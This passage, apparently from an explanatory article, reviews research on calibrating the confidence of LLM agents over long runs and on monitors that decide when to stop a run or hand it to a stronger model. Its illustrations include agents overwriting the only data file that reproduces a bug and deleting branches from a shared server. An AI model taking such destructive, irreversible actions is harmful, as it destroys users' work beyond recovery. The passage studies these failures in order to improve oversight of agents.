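Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that always takes two steps, with one toss of a fair coin deciding both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives an estimate of 0.25 for the run, but the run succeeds half the time.

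Now suppose the same coin flip decides both steps, with step 1 succeeding on heads and step 2 on tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is still perfectly calibrated, and the product of the two is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

The product leaves out the correlation between the steps. If two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

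With both probabilities at 0.5, this gives 0.5 when ρ is 1, 0.25 when it is 0, and 0 when it is −1.

Multiplication works if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. For the two coin agents, that gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0 = 0. But these conditional chances are hard to measure late in a run, because few runs are still error-free by then. If 5% of error-free runs go wrong at each step, only about 8 in 100 remain error-free after 50 steps.

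### Overconfidence and correlation pull in opposite directions

Overconfidence makes the product of step confidences too high. If an agent states 99% confidence for steps that succeed 97% of the time, the product over 50 independent steps is 61%, but the actual success rate is 22%. This happens with a calibration error of only 0.02, which would be excellent for a single prediction. Positive correlation between step errors makes the product too low, because the errors cluster in a few runs and more of the other runs have none.

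Lin and colleagues measured the effects of both overconfidence and correlation. When a model answered chains of four separate questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition with a measurable correlation, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468 and correlation by only 0.048.

Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of up to 50 steps. A planner built into the simulator computed how many steps remained to the goal, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that number. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of making no wrong step, but 62% of the runs that reached step 20 had made none. For 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

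A run without a wrong step can still fail. The published figures imply that about 68 of 311 such runs failed, probably because the agent wandered without getting closer to the goal. A coding agent that reads one irrelevant file after another could fail in the same way.

Recovering from a wrong step didn't often lead to success either. In 60% of the runs with a wrong step, the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of the runs with a wrong step succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error, though harder chores probably also led to both more errors and more failures. At the first wrong step, the agent's average confidence in its action was 0.86.

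### Calibration at each checkpoint

Instead of multiplying step confidences, a monitor can ask the agent at several checkpoints how likely the whole run is to succeed, as in the mid-run forecasts on SWE-bench Pro. Under the definition Lin and colleagues use, such forecasts are calibrated only if they are calibrated at each checkpoint separately. For example, 70% of the runs with a forecast of 0.7 at step 20 must eventually succeed, and the same must hold for runs with that forecast at step 40.

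Their metric, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), pairs each checkpoint's forecast with the run's final outcome, then computes an ordinary ECE over all the pairs. It needs no labels for individual steps.

Because TC-ECE pools the checkpoints, errors at different stages can cancel. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.6 chance of success whenever a run reaches step 5 or step 40. Of 100 runs that reach step 5, 70 eventually succeed, 50 of them before step 40. The other 50 runs reach step 40, and 20 of those succeed. Over all 150 forecasts, the success rate is 90/150 = 0.6, so the TC-ECE is 0. Yet the forecast is 10 points too low at step 5 and 20 points too high at step 40, when detecting a failing run matters most. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each stage (the average forecast minus the success rate).

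### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues applied these measures to two tasks besides the chains of questions, using four models in total. HotpotQA questions usually took about three steps and at most six, while ALFWorld runs could last 50. They compared each model's forecasts with a baseline that used only the current step number.

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | TC-ECE | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | Better at ranking |
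|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −10 | +29 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +25 | +61 | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −12 | +42 | Step number |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30 | +83 | Step number |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 forecasts. Two of the models were underconfident early, which the pooled TC-ECE does not show.

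The step number is a good predictor on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, while failing runs continue until they reach the limit. Its AUROC was 0.755 on Qwen's runs, compared with 0.533 for the model's stated confidence. On Llama's runs, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, so Llama was more confident in runs that failed.

Recalibration over pooled checkpoints lowered TC-ECE without solving these problems. Llama's TC-ECE fell below 0.001 because nearly every forecast became the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but its late overconfidence barely changed.

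None of these tasks involves coding, and the long runs come from small models, so the gaps may be a different size for a current coding agent. But the comparison with a step counter is easy to repeat. A team that wants to stop runs when confidence drops should first check whether a step limit works as well.

### Why uncertainty can fall during a run

The product of step confidences can only shrink as a run continues, but a real agent may become more certain as it learns about the project. Oh and colleagues try to account for both directions. They write the total uncertainty of a run as

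U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(actionᵢ) + U(observationᵢ)]

Each term measures how unpredictable an item is, given the history and the state of the system. An observation is what comes back after an action, such as a tool's output or the user's reply.

With entropy as the measure, no term is negative, so this total can't fall either. But the uncertainty about the next action can. Suppose the agent in the logout example asks whether the session limit is in seconds or minutes, and both answers are equally likely. The reply adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, but the agent now knows which number to write. The total therefore isn't a direct measure of risk, because a run with several good questions can have a higher total than a run in which the agent confidently guesses.

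Oh and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty estimator should account for what each action does and lower its estimate when the agent gathers useful information. Averaging the uncertainty of every action doesn't do this. In their tests on simulated telecom support, the average fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. An agent may become certain after settling on a wrong answer as well as after finding the right one.

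### Methods that carry uncertainty forward

One way to model recovery is to treat a run as movement between a few states. Lin and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Tran-Truong and Le. Suppose that at each step an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing successfully and a 5% chance of going off track. An agent that is off track has a 10% chance of getting back and a 10% chance of failing for good. Otherwise, the agent stays in the same state. Let r be the chance of eventual success from on track and s the chance from off track. Then

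r = 0.10 + 0.85r + 0.05s

s = 0.10r + 0.80s

The solution is r = 0.8 and s = 0.4. An agent that has left the right track can still succeed, and the estimate rises again if it returns to it. However, it is difficult to tell whether a coding agent is on track.

Another approach, SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), adds up the uncertainty of the steps but gives more weight to those that matter most. Suppose one run has eight file reads with an uncertainty of 0.5 each and two edits at 0.1, while another has eight reads at 0.1 and two edits at 0.5. The plain averages are 0.42 and 0.18, so the first run looks more uncertain. If an edit counts ten times as much as a read, the weighted averages are 0.21 and 0.39, and the second run looks more uncertain.

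In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues adapted SAUP to SWE-rebench, a set of tasks from real software projects. SAUP learns its weights and measures distances in meaning between steps, while their version uses fixed weights for different kinds of action and signals available through a model provider's interface. When uncertainty at a step is high, the agent regenerates that step.

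With GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, this lowered the average uncertainty of a run by 6% to 20% and raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6 percentage points. Runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. The drop in uncertainty is weak evidence, because regenerating the most uncertain steps would tend to lower the score even if the new steps were no better. The gain in solved tasks is more convincing, although 15.6 points is the largest gain among the three models.

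Results for single programs show the opposite. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, regenerating code because a model was uncertain lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 configurations, by 3 to 10 points. Regenerating it after a verification check raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points on one benchmark and 8 to 20 on another. Both sets of results can be right, because a long run gives an agent more chances to correct itself.

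In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared several ways of scoring whole runs. They tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, three of which simulate customer service. For each model on each task set, they took the best AUROC within each family of methods. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Extra work per task | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 |
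| The model judges its own run | 1 model call | 0.691 |
| Repeated runs use similar actions | 3 runs | 0.705 |
| Repeated runs end with consistent messages | 3 runs and 6 text comparisons | 0.603 |
| A second model judges whether repeated runs had the same outcome | 3 runs and 3 model calls | 0.686 |

These averages are optimistic, since a developer can't pick the best variant after seeing the results. The choice of variant matters most for token probabilities, because the scores from different turns have to be combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging one score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn's score gave 0.23.

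Step weights modelled on SAUP did badly. On the customer-service tasks, the better of two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.434, below chance and below the 0.53 from a simple score for the last turn. Bouchard and Chauhan don't present this as a test of the original SAUP, because their records lacked the information it needs. Almeida and colleagues also measured a different outcome, whether acting on the score led to more solved tasks. Still, a team can't assume that sensible-looking weights will transfer to its own agent. Asking the model to judge its finished run is a starting point that requires fewer resources, and it did better on most of these tasks.

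### Equal risk, different decisions

As noted earlier, knowing a run's failure risk isn't enough to decide whether to intervene. Zhang and colleagues use the intervention advantage instead, which is the expected value of intervening now minus the expected value of continuing:

A = E[value if the controller intervenes] − E[value if the agent continues]

Suppose two coding runs each have an 82% chance of failing if the agent continues. In run A, the agent has been editing the wrong module, but the project is intact and a stronger model could take over. In run B, the agent has overwritten the only data file that reproduces the bug, so even a stronger model would have an 18% chance of succeeding. A correct patch scores 100 points, a wrong one loses 100, handing over to the stronger model loses 5, and stopping scores 0.

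| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the agent continues | 82% | 82% |
| Value of continuing | −64 | −64 |
| Chance of success after handing over | 80% | 18% |
| Value of handing over | 55 | −69 |
| Advantage of handing over | 119 | −5 |
| Best action | Hand over | Stop |

A rule that uses only the failure risk has to treat both runs alike, and recalibrating the risk doesn't change that. Handing over both runs gives a total of −14 and stopping both gives 0, but handing over run A and stopping run B gives 55.

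This situation was common when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld. They replayed runs to a chosen point and tried each option from there. When a monitor estimated the risk of failure at above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and stopping was best in 48%. Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over, rather than the risk of failure, reduced the average loss relative to always choosing the best option by about four fifths.

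In a live test on 300 new tasks, two controllers could each hand over to GPT-5.4. The one trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%. The one that reacted to failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The first was clearly better, but it scored only 0.03 points more per task than stopping immediately would have, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1. The test therefore doesn't show that the agent was worth running.

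The best evidence for coding agents comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, in which Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure partway through a run. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the tasks without intervention. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail and restarting them from scratch raised this only to 66.8%, while the researchers' own restart method raised it to 71.8%. The benefit of predicting failure therefore depended almost entirely on how the run was restarted. The researchers point out that a failing run may still contain useful edits, which a fresh start would throw away.

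A team whose agent works in a container can measure this by saving a snapshot and continuing from it with and without the intervention. Where replay isn't possible, Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot, the intervention turned about 12% of failing runs into successes and 56% of successful runs into failures. At those rates, it would help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time, and theirs failed 89% of the time. The 56% is rough because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without the intervention.

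The benefit of intervening also changes during a run. Lin and colleagues note that handing over control is worth most before an irreversible action. Before an agent deletes branches from a shared server, asking the user can still prevent the loss. Once the only copy is gone, the estimated risk of failure may be much higher, but asking can no longer save the work.
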